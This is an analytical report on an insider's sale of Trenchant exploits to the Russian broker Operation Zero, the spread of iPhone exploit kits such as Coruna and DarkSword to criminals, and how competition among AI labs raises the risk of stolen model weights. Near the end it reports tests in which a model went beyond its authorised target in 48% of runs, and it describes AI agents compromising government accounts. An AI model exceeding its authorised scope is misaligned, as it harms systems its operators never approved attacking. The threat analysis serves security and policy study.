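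In April 2022 Williams opened an anonymous email account as "John Taylor", wrote to Operation Zero, and agreed to sell a first exploit for $240,000. Prosecutors say he chose this broker because it paid the most. He signed a separate contract for each item, and Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes the terms. Operation Zero paid an initial sum after confirming that the code worked, and promised more if it kept working. One contract also included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. In another, from December 2023, the broker promised $2 million for a single item, in line with a bounty it had advertised that September.

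Trenchant kept its exploits on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. This protected them from outside hackers, but Williams copied files onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney without setting off an alert. He then moved them to a personal computer, removed details that pointed to him or to Trenchant, encrypted them, and sent them to the broker.

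Trenchant received its first warning in October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, when the FBI told the company that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant opened an inquiry and had Williams supervise the person who ran it. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, apart from a former employee who had connected an air-gapped device to the internet. In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer by video call, and the company later fired him. The developer, who denied any theft and had worked only on iPhones, said colleagues told him that the company suspected him of leaking Chrome browser exploits.

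Williams sold at least one more item after learning that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. In June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract for the eighth item and sent the code days before an interview with the FBI. When agents asked him on 2 July how somebody could have taken files off the secure network, he described copying them to an external device, which was his own method. On 6 August they showed him payment receipts, his contracts and evidence of the anonymous accounts, and he confessed.

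*United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, accuses Williams of stealing eight trade secrets that he meant to sell to a buyer in Russia. It does not charge him with espionage. His lawyer argued that the exploits were unclassified commercial products, that Williams had picked those least likely to do harm, and that nobody had shown he knew they would reach the Russian government. But when the Department announced the sentence, it pointed out that Operation Zero openly advertised the Russian government as a customer. Williams therefore had clear notice of where the exploits might go.

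Williams's contracts promised up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. *Confirmed Historical Prices* divides the $1.3 million by eight to get about $162,000 per exploit, and contrasts this with the advertised $20 million. This comparison exaggerates the discount because Williams sold components rather than complete phone exploit chains, and because the agreed price averaged about $500,000 per exploit.

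Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026. She also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, his house in Washington and luxury goods.

The size of the loss is uncertain. Williams admitted the Justice Department's figure of $35 million in his plea, but it appears to come from an estimate he gave in an FBI interview of what two of the eight items were worth. In May, Zero Day reported that the court had ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, on top of $1.3 million in restitution that he already owed. The companies' evidence was under seal, and the court cancelled the hearing at which they would have argued for more. As a result, neither the $35 million nor the $10 million figure has been tested in public, and neither measures the harm to the agencies that relied on the exploits.

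### Sanctions on the broker

On the day Williams was sentenced, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, listed Zelenyuk and Matrix LLC, which trades as Operation Zero. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026) dates Matrix to September 2021, so the firm was about seven months old when Williams first wrote to it. OFAC also listed three of Zelenyuk's associates and two companies in Dubai, one of them a newer broker called Advance Security Solutions.

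MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes OFAC's finding that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom OFAC did not name. According to Zero Day, one of the sanctioned associates is a suspected member of the ransomware gang Trickbot. This suggests that the broker had criminal contacts, but does not show that the gang received Trenchant's exploits.

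The sanctions freeze any assets under American jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to deal with those listed. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* adds that the freeze extends to any company at least half owned by those listed. The sanctions were the first under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. It is doubtful that they have much practical effect on a Russian firm that pays in cryptocurrency. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says Zelenyuk probably set up one of the Dubai companies partly to get around earlier sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

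### Vetting, seniority and exclusivity

Williams had the kind of record that vetters look for. He had helped to certify products for Australia's classified networks while at the signals directorate, and had worked for Trenchant and its predecessor for about six years before the first known theft. A check when he joined would probably have found nothing. A later review of his finances might have raised questions, since he spent more than $715,000 on holidays in about three years. But he earned over $775,000 in 2024 alone, so he could have explained the spending.

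His rank did more to protect him. Someone who can read all of a network's logs knows what its monitoring records, and someone who oversees a leak inquiry can steer it away from himself. Joshua Schulte, the Vault 7 leaker, had also abused administrator privileges, though on a barely monitored network. Trenchant had alerts and an air gap, but it apparently didn't require a second person to approve any copying of exploits to a portable drive. Its inquiry should also have reported to someone without access to the stolen code. Prosecutors have not accused Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

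Trenchant promised to supply only the United States and its allies, but that promise did not restrict where the code went once an employee had copied it. Operation Zero advertised that it sold only to buyers outside NATO. The South Korean broker fits that description because South Korea, though an American ally, is not in NATO. Zero Day infers that Operation Zero may have resold the code, but the route is unproven. Williams could not tell where the exploits he sold had gone, though he had signed a contract for each.

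After the case, some activists questioned whether private companies should develop exploits at all. Uren (2025) thinks governments have no realistic alternative, as he explains in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*. The NSA needs exploits that stay secret for years and does not want to lend them to agencies that might expose them, such as the FBI, which may have to defend its methods in court. Many smaller agencies cannot build their own. Uren expects stricter personnel security instead, which would help. Bringing the work in-house would not have removed the risk of insider theft, since the CIA lost its tools to one of its own engineers.

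### Whether AI makes exploits cheaper

Models now do in hours some of the work that brokers pay for. No confirmed sale since the April 2026 models shows how this has affected prices. The best evidence is Crowdfense's price list, where the top offers for iPhone and Android exploit chains are the same as in 2024. Brokers rarely update their lists, so this is weak evidence that the market is stable.

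The evidence on what exploits cost to make is better, at least for cheap ones. Ellis cites CVE-Genie, an AI system that reproduced 51% of a set of publicly known flaws from 2024 and 2025 at $2.77 each. Such flaws remain useful until targets install the patch, so a buyer with poorly maintained targets has less reason to pay for a zero-day. Prices for exploits of known flaws have probably fallen, or soon will.

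AI may also shorten an exploit's useful life. In 2025 Google's bug-finding agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the database software SQLite that Google believed attackers were already preparing to use. As more parties search the same code with similar models, two of them will more often find the same flaw, and an exclusive contract with one finder does not bind the other. Finders would lose income first, because staged payments end when the exploit stops working. Buyers would pay less for each exploit but need replacements more often, so their total spending could rise or fall.

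Prices for exploits against the hardest targets could well rise. Apple introduced a new memory protection in September 2025, and Ellis argues that a working exploit chain against the best-defended phones and browsers now costs more than the maker spends on blocking that whole class of attack. Buyers have not given up, however. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, up from 75 the year before, and spyware companies used more of them than government groups did. Anthropic expects AI to favour defenders eventually, because developers will fix flaws before releasing code, though attackers might benefit first. If that is right, exploits for well-maintained software could become cheaper for a few years and then scarcer and more expensive than before.

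Much depends on whether these targets still require human experts. Ellis thinks they do, and that AI widens the experts' lead. The main evidence is that elite security teams built all three top systems in a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Mythos Preview's exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine weaken this argument, but the model was given the flaws and their fixes in advance, and a complete exploit chain for a phone requires several more steps. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's "Elite" challenges.

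There is no public evidence that a broker has bought access to a restricted model or replaced its finders with AI. A broker has good reason to try, since with a model it could avoid paying a finder and the risk that the finder sells the same exploit to someone else. The sanctions bar American AI companies from serving Operation Zero, but Zelenyuk could apply for access through a front company or run an open-weight model without anyone's approval.

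Brokers might also lose customers to firms that sell access instead of exploits. Ellis paraphrases Dowd as saying that buyers want an effect and would happily pay for a simple script that achieved it. Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, put the price of breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry at about $55,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through AISI's Zero Energy network cost well under 1% of that, although a small test network is different from a real ministry's. Most of what i-Soon charged for was presumably skilled labour, so if models can do that work on real networks, the price of a break-in could fall sharply while a good iPhone exploit chain still costs millions.

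## How criminals reuse hacking tools built by others

Few criminals can pay what governments pay for an iPhone exploit chain, but they can still get one after its first owner has finished with it, and it will still work on phones that haven't been updated. The best-documented example is Coruna, which Google traced through three users in 2025. Coruna is an exploit kit, a package of exploits with code that checks each visiting device and runs the exploits that work on it.

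### Coruna's three users

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) reports that in February 2025 Google researchers captured part of an exploit chain used by a customer of a surveillance company. Google named neither the customer nor the company. The code ran inside a web page, checked that the visitor had a real iPhone, identified the model and software version, and loaded a matching exploit for the browser.

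That summer the same code appeared on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including sites for shops, local services and sellers of industrial equipment. Google attributed these attacks to UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group, which targeted only selected iPhone users in one area. At the end of the year Google found the kit on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, most of them about finance. UNC6691, a criminal group in China, used these sites to attack any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone, in any location. One site imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged people to open it on an iPhone.

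As far as Google could tell, all three users had the same exploits and the same code for selecting them. Google could not compare every part, because it obtained only the browser exploits from the Ukrainian attacks before their server went offline. The users chose victims differently, and the criminals' payload (the software an exploit installs) was designed for theft. It searched notes for the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets, read QR codes in saved images, and could load modules aimed at 18 apps, most of them wallets. Google did not recover the two earlier users' payloads.

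The criminals' payload wrote its log messages in Chinese, and some of its comments contained emojis and seemed to be written by a language model. The exploits had comments in native English. The criminals had evidently acquired the exploits, which were the difficult part of the attack, and added the easier payload, perhaps with AI help. Google collected the whole kit of 23 exploits in five complete chains from the scam sites. In one place, the criminals had carelessly installed a debugging version, which left the exploits readable and revealed their internal names.

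iVerify, a mobile security firm, called this the first known mass attack on iPhones, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Smalley's *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (2026) reports that criminals used the fake Chinese sites to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices.

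### Why the old flaws still worked

Coruna was already out of date when Google first saw it. The browser exploit captured in February 2025 used a flaw that Apple had fixed 13 months earlier, and by the time the kit reached the scam sites, the fix was nearly two years old. None of the kit's exploit chains worked on the current version of iOS, the iPhone's operating system.

The Coruna kit covered iOS versions from 13.0 (September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023), so someone who had stopped updating at almost any point in those four years was vulnerable. A spy usually wants one particular person's phone, and the kit is useless if that person has installed the updates. A thief can attack everyone who visits a website and steal from those who haven't updated. Patches therefore reduce a kit's value much more for spies than for criminals, which gives an owner a reason to sell an ageing kit. Google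 thought Coruna's spread pointed to an active market in "second hand" exploits, though it could not establish how the kit had changed hands.

Apps have begun to pressure users who ignore updates. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) reports that on 30 November WhatsApp announced it would require everyone on a vulnerable version of iOS to update over the following weeks. A few days earlier, Telegram had warned its users that just opening a website could infect their phones. Neither company named the tools, but The Hacker News thought they were probably kits such as Coruna and DarkSword, a newer kit for later versions of iOS.

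### Who built Coruna

Rocky Cole, iVerify's co-founder, believes Coruna very likely came from the US government. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes his reasons: English-speaking programmers apparently wrote Coruna, it cost millions of dollars to develop, and it resembles other code publicly attributed to the United States. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but American allies also employ English-speaking programmers and spend heavily on exploits.

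The Russian security firm Kaspersky found a more specific link to Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign it had discovered in 2023 on iPhones connected to its own office network. Kaspersky's *Coruna* reports that one of the kit's five kernel exploits is an updated version of one from that campaign. The other four share its underlying code, and the developers wrote two of them after Kaspersky had exposed the campaign. The kit therefore seems to be the continuing work of one developer or team, rather than a collection bought from different sellers. Kaspersky (2026) says it is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits for the kit and the campaign, but this does not identify the author. Russia's security service blamed the NSA for Triangulation in 2023, but published no technical proof.

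Trenchant is the L3Harris unit whose manager, Peter Williams, sold exploits to Operation Zero. Its reported link to Coruna comes from two former L3Harris employees, who told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. Schneier on Security notes that both knew the company's iPhone tools and spoke anonymously. Smalley goes further, stating as fact that someone stole the kit from a defence contractor and connecting it directly to Williams.

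The public record does not establish that second claim. Zero Day notes that the court documents do not identify the tools Williams stole, and the US Treasury has not named the unauthorised user who received some of them from Operation Zero. The dates fit, since Williams was selling exploits from 2022 to 2025 and Coruna's code checks for versions of iOS up to December 2023. A suspected Russian group was also among Coruna's users. But Williams sold eight items, some of them only components, which do not obviously account for a kit of 23 exploits. Nor has anyone explained how a surveillance company's customer had Coruna before it appeared in Ukraine. Trenchant probably wrote at least some of the kit, and Williams may well have been the source of the leak, but one of Trenchant's customers could also have lost it, or a target could have captured it when it was used against them.

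### DarkSword

Two weeks after its report on Coruna, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) described a second kit that had spread in a similar way. DarkSword uses six flaws to take over iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google first saw it in November 2025, on a fake Snapchat site aimed at users in Saudi Arabia. Later that month, Google found the kit in Turkey, in activity associated with the Turkish surveillance vendor PARS Defense, and in January 2026 a different PARS customer used the kit in Malaysia. UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, was attacking Ukrainians with DarkSword by December 2025.

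Each of these users installed different malware, and their copies of the kit also differed. The group behind the Saudi attacks had a version that sent some phones the wrong exploit and at first did not account for iOS 18.7, released two months earlier. Google inferred that someone may have written this code months before the group acquired or used it. The PARS version chose the right exploit and encrypted it in transit. UNC6353's version also chose correctly but supported nothing later than iOS 18.6, even though the group started using the kit after the others. Perhaps a common supplier had sold copies at different stages of development. UNC6353, a suspected Russian group, obtained both Coruna and DarkSword, which would also fit a regular supplier, but Google has not identified one.

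*An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a newer version of DarkSword appeared publicly on GitHub within a week of the March disclosure, giving criminals code they could adapt. It is unclear whether the researchers' publicity prompted the release. Google had reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all six, so the people at risk were again those who had not updated.

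The criminals who adopted the kits were better at finding victims than at writing exploits. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that bought online advertisements leading to pages that attacked iPhones. The paper links more than 480 advertising domains to the operation between 12 May and 17 November 2026, with targets in over 47 countries. The operation checked each visitor's version of iOS and chose among up to four kits, including Coruna and DarkSword. For every stolen wallet, it recorded which advertising channel had brought in the victim.

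Source code that the operators accidentally exposed shows that they were trying to reach more phones. Of the two other kits, SilkPath was meant for versions of iOS that Coruna did not cover, and GhostWave was meant for phones already patched against DarkSword. Important exploit files for both were missing, so the code does not show whether either kit worked. If GhostWave worked, the criminals could also attack people who had kept their phones updated.

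Others sold access to potential victims. DeadTag, an operation that sells web traffic, re-registered expired domains from which websites were still loading code. Pogorelec reports that the network involved more than 660 such domains and thousands of websites, which together received an estimated 135 million visits a month. One group bought some of this traffic and attacked visitors with Coruna and DarkSword. The researchers did not report how many phones the group infected, and the number of visits is a poor guide because most visitors would not have had a vulnerable iPhone.

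Criminals can also use advertising platforms to show an exploit only to phones on which it will work, because the platforms let buyers select people by device and software version (Parker, 2026, *Half-Click Attacks*). iVerify recorded a DarkSword attack that began when an Instagram ad loaded, before the user had tapped anything. According to Pogorelec, the same person later clicked a link that delivered a different version of DarkSword, apparently from an unrelated attacker.

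### The Hacking Team leak

Criminals moved much faster in July 2015, after an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of files from the spyware company Hacking Team. The files contained a working exploit for a Flash zero-day, a flaw that Adobe did not yet know about. Within about two days, the operators of Angler, Neutrino and Nuclear, three exploit kits that criminals could rent, had added the exploit to their products. Adobe released a fix on 8 July, three days after the leak. Two more Flash zero-days from the same files became public within a week.

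The security firm Malwarebytes called this one of the fastest cases of its kind on record, and suggested that Hacking Team's detailed instructions had helped. The criminals also already had kits that attacked Flash on large numbers of computers, so they needed only to replace one exploit with another. Unlike Coruna's later users, they briefly had an attack that worked even against people who had installed every update.

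### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, first sold in 2012, is a commercial program that security testers use to imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. Its maker screens customers, but criminals removed the licence checks from copies and shared them. By 2016 a bank-robbing gang was using the program so regularly that researchers named the gang Cobalt. Ransomware groups later adopted it widely.

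Efforts to suppress these copies have had some success. In 2022 Google published signatures for detecting 34 older releases of the program, because cracked copies tend to lag behind the version on sale. In 2023 Fortra, which owns the program, joined Microsoft and a health-sector security group in obtaining an American court order against the servers that criminals were using to run it. In June 2024 police in several countries flagged 690 internet addresses associated with criminal use, and service providers took 593 of them offline within a week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see in use had fallen by 80% over two years.

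Criminals still use the program, however. Recorded Future (2026) lists Beacon, the part of Cobalt Strike that runs on a victim's machine, among the malware most often associated with attackers' activity after a break-in. Taking a server offline does not delete the program, so the server's operator can start again elsewhere. Fortra's figure also does not count criminals who switched to similar tools, such as the free program Sliver. An AI developer whose weights had leaked would face the same difficulty, although the hardware needed to run a large model might make some copies easier to find.

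### How long criminals waited

The delay between a tool's first use and its use by criminals varies from months to years. The estimates below are rough because they depend on when somebody noticed each use.

| Tool | First known use | First known criminal use | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coruna | February 2025; 2023 for an earlier version of one exploit | End of 2025 | About 10 months for the kit; at least 2 years for the exploit | Google Threat Intelligence Group; Kaspersky |
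| DarkSword | November 2025 | About May 2026 | About 6 months; under 2 months from its release on GitHub | Google Threat Intelligence Group; Roshan and Stein |
| Hacking Team's Flash exploit | Unknown | July 2015 | Unknown from first use; about 2 days from the leak | Malwarebytes |
| Cobalt Strike | 2012, when it went on sale | 2016 at the latest | Up to 4 years | Fortra; press reports |

The May date for DarkSword is the least certain. The MoldyRoost campaign began then, but Roshan and Stein do not say when it first used each kit, and its earliest advertisements may have carried only Coruna. Criminals were certainly using DarkSword by the autumn. IBTimes UK's *Unpatched iPhones Are Being Targeted by P7 DarkSword Spyware* (2026) describes an October variant built to steal from cryptocurrency wallets.

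Public release did more than anything else to shorten the time before criminals reused a tool. Hacking Team's exploit reached criminals within days of publication, WannaCry used EternalBlue within four weeks, and DarkSword probably took less than two months. Coruna took longer because it passed privately from one user to the next. A resale market shortens the wait for criminals who would otherwise depend on a leak, but they still have to find a seller and pay.

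Once criminals have a tool, good packaging makes it easier to use. Coruna selected the right exploit for each phone automatically, so its users did not need to understand how the exploits worked. The mistakes in the Saudi copy of DarkSword suggest that its operators did not fully understand or test it. Documentation helps people who want to change a tool, as Hacking Team's instructions apparently did. Slow patching means that a tool is still worth having when criminals acquire it two years late, though it does not bring the tool to them any sooner. Smalley reports that iVerify found 0.7 infections per 1,000 scans of company phones, compared with 1.07 for consumers' phones, a difference the firm attributes partly to companies enforcing updates.

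A capable AI model would need less packaging than any of these tools, because users can instruct it in ordinary language and ask it to explain the results. Once someone had a stolen model running, it could adapt an old exploit or write a new one, which Coruna's criminal users apparently relied on others to do. The delays in the table are therefore a poor guide to how soon a leaked model would become useful to criminals, and could well overstate the time it would take.

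### The cases nobody discovered

Researchers can count only the tools they discover, and they are more likely to discover a tool once criminals use it, because criminals attack so many people. A kit that one intelligence agency uses sparingly for ten years and then discards may never be reported. Government-grade tools therefore probably reach criminals less often than the known cases suggest.

The figures may also understate the delays, since the first use is often the hardest to see. Google first saw Coruna in 2025, but Kaspersky traced one of its exploits back to 2023. Criminals may also use a tool for some time before anyone notices, which would make the delays look longer than they are. The size of these errors is unknown, so the figures cannot provide a reliable average.

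The usual warning systems can miss even widespread criminal use. Starks (2026) reports in *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* that iVerify saw no case in which Apple had sent a threat notification to the owner of a phone infected with Coruna or DarkSword. The firm suggested that Apple may focus too much on governments and well-known spyware companies. iVerify sells phone security, so it has an interest in finding such gaps. Its figures are also incomplete, because they cover only people who chose to scan their phones or whose employers did, and some of the attackers erased their traces before anyone looked.

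## How competition between AI labs changes the risk

The tools that leaked from governments, contractors and spyware firms were mostly exploits. Frontier labs have models that can write exploits, and several labs are trying to build the best one. Past leaks help us judge the risk from these labs only to the extent that a stolen model resembles a leaked exploit.

### A leaked exploit and a stolen model

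| Property | Leaked exploit | Stolen model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf life after a patch | Ends on each machine that installs the fix | Continues, because the model can look for other flaws and can turn the fix itself into an exploit for machines without it |
| Ease of copying | Small file that anyone can copy in seconds; a victim may also capture it during an attack | Very large files that are harder to move unnoticed; an attack exposes the model's output but not its weights |
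| Computing power needed | An ordinary computer | Servers with specialised chips, and more of them for better results |
| Skill needed | Little if the exploit is well packaged, much more if the user has to adapt it | Engineers to set the model up, then mostly instructions in ordinary language |
| Chance of recall | None, though a patch can make the exploit useless | None, and nothing does the work of a patch |
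| Chance of detection | Use can reveal which exploit leaked, though sometimes years later | A large transfer may reveal the theft, but later attacks are hard to trace to the model |

The main difference is that a stolen model loses value more gradually than an exploit. IAPS contrasts a stockpile of exploits, which is a fixed inventory, with a system that finds flaws on demand in the software a particular target uses. The stolen model still loses value because defenders can run an equally good model over their own code and fix what it finds, and because newer models eventually make it obsolete.

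Computing power limits who could use a stolen model, but the cost of each attack is low. Constantin reports that one of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs against AISI's Zero Energy network took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of model usage. That price is for a model running on OpenAI's own hardware, and a thief would have to buy or rent suitable machines. This might stop a small gang, but not a government. Two holders of the same weights could also get quite different results depending on their computing power, whereas EternalBlue was much the same weapon for anyone who had it. AISI found that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance on simulated attacks by up to 59%.

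The evidence on detection comes from open-weight models and from attacks in which nobody could identify the model. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article on Chinese hacking, describes a July attack on Taiwan's government in which up to eight AI agents worked for four days and compromised at least 85 accounts. The Israeli security firm Dream analysed the attackers' tool but could not determine which model it ran on. Researchers matched Jian to the NSA's EpMe because the copy preserved the original's peculiarities, but freshly written exploits may not contain such clues. The article also argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because their developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report criminal misuse. A thief running a stolen American model on private servers would be harder to trace for the same reason.

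Government leaks are a reasonable guide to how someone might steal a model, since an insider with a portable drive can threaten both government secrets and models, but we can't infer much from them about how long the harm would last.

### Successive leads in 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three weeks later. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview, a difference too small to rank the two models.

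GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest narrow tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. The two leading models scored much closer to each other than to these other models from their own makers.

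Anthropic kept its clear lead on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for hardened software, and in May it regained the lead on AISI's ranges with a newer version of Mythos Preview. But in September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench. A competitor had passed Mythos Preview's April result within about five months on the test where Anthropic had been furthest ahead.

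OpenAI followed in November with GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear whether OpenAI leads now, because AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other labs' models later. Google's Gemini models held none of these leads, although Google also competes in this field through its bug-finding agent, Big Sleep.

### Scores and customers

AI labs advertise their models' hacking ability much as they advertise other skills. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists cybersecurity, software engineering and science among the fields in which the model is state of the art. A lab can see from its rivals' published results exactly what it has to beat, whereas intelligence agencies could not easily tell how far behind a rival they were, because agencies never published scores for their exploits.

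The same page also advertises that the model stays within bounds. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Customers want a security tool that stays within bounds, so competition can reward some kinds of safety. But the test only measures whether a model exceeds its instructions, and following instructions doesn't protect against someone who steals the model and tells it to attack.

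The security market gives labs another reason to compete. On 7 May, a month after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders (Axios, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). Anthropic had by then given Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, and the White House had reportedly urged it not to add more. OpenAI was meanwhile helping federal agencies, state and local governments and American allies sign up for its own programme. Anthropic later expanded Glasswing to about 150 organisations, including Samsung and NATO, in more than 15 countries (The Next Web, *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*).

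Competition has pushed both companies to offer their cybersecurity models to more organisations, but they have still turned away business. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse.

### Deliberate training or a by-product

If hacking ability comes with general coding skill, any lab that builds a good programming model will also get a model that can hack well. A lab then couldn't leave this race just by choosing not to train for hacking, as it could if models learned to hack only through deliberate training.

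Much of the evidence supports the second explanation. According to The Decoder, AISI has suggested that GPT-5.5's hacking ability came from general progress rather than explicit training. Models have also improved at cyber tasks about as quickly as at general software work, which fits this explanation. GPT-6 Astra, another general-purpose model, reached its ExploitBench score while making large gains in mathematics and computer use. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a lab could train a general model on hacking exercises without announcing it.

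GPT-6 Cyber is the clearest case of deliberate training for offensive cyber capability. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model was trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a test on known Linux flaws. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 of them and wrote working exploits for 948, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 exploits with the same supporting software.

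That fivefold gap overstates the effect of the cyber training. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra, which was already far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so part of the gap comes from the better general model. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on the ExploitGym benchmark, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Both are cyber versions, so much of the improvement may have come from the general models they are based on. Comparing GPT-6 Cyber with GPT-6 Astra under identical conditions would isolate the effect of the training.

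A "cyber" model may also score higher partly because it refuses fewer requests. Axios described GPT-5.5-Cyber as a more permissive version of GPT-5.5, and making a model more permissive changes which requests it accepts rather than its underlying knowledge.

Models' offensive cyber ability probably comes mostly from general progress, and deliberate training adds to it. A lab therefore cannot easily stop competing on cyber capability while it still competes on general capability. A new company that sets out to build a coding assistant may likewise end up with weights worth stealing and security designed for a less dangerous product.

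### Government demand

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the NSA to help the agency use Mythos for offensive operations. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, notes that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the arrangement, who said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations or only adapt and set up the model. Other outlets mostly repeated the Financial Times account, so their articles add little to its reliability.

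If the account is right, the NSA wanted the model even though its parent department, the Pentagon, was in a public dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and tried to exclude it from contracts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* traces the dispute to Anthropic's wish to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, adds that the White House had publicly barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's products. An agency that works around such obstacles presumably sees a large advantage in having the best available model, which gives each lab a reason to compete to supply it.

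Government use also creates new ways for the capability to leak. If the NSA wrote an exploit with Mythos and used it, others could capture it, as probably happened with EpMe. If the agency ran the model on its own machines, it would have to protect the weights as well as the lab, and it has already lost one collection of tools.

The "AI Force" is much weaker evidence of demand for hacking tools. President Donald Trump announced it on 19 September 2026 and likened it to the Space Force, the military service he created in his first term (ABC News, *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'*, 2026). He rejected calls for new guardrails on AI at the same time, and the White House did not immediately clarify whether the body would be military or civilian, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump to Form ‘AI Force’* (2026). Three days after the announcement, Graham (2026),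 in *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*, found few details about its mission or authority.

Later appointments and name changes have not made its purpose much clearer. In October the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the White House's AI portfolio, but *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes that job as broad domestic technology and economic policy. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now lists only its two most senior officials, so outsiders are less likely to learn what it buys.

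A decision about testing is better evidence of how the government weighs speed against caution. A draft executive order would have set up voluntary government cybersecurity tests, with companies submitting frontier models up to 90 days before release. The Next Web reports that the White House withdrew the draft in May over concerns that it would make the US less competitive with China. The version Trump signed in June cut the period to 30 days.

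### The chance of at least one leak

Competition increases the number of organisations that have a model worth stealing. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose for illustration that each lab has a 5% chance per year of a serious leak, in which a hostile outsider obtains the weights of its best model. If only one lab has a model worth stealing, the yearly chance of a leak is 5%.

Now suppose four labs have one and their risks are independent. Each lab has a 95% chance of avoiding a leak in a given year, so the chance that all four do is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 81.5%, and the chance of at least one leak is 18.5%. In general, if *n* labs each have a yearly probability *p* of a leak, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

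Competition may also make each lab less careful. If haste doubles each lab's yearly risk of a leak to 10%, the chance of at least one leak among the four rises to 34.4%. The CIA's rush to build tools before the Vault 7 leak is a precedent. But competition also gives labs a commercial reason to guard their weights, because a lab that loses them may lose its lead. Each lab's actual risk depends on how capable an attacker its security could withstand.

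The labs share suppliers, so their risks are linked. Amazon's cloud service, for example, sells both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's models. Labs may also use the same security software, contractors or outside testers. An attacker who compromised a shared supplier might reach several labs at once.

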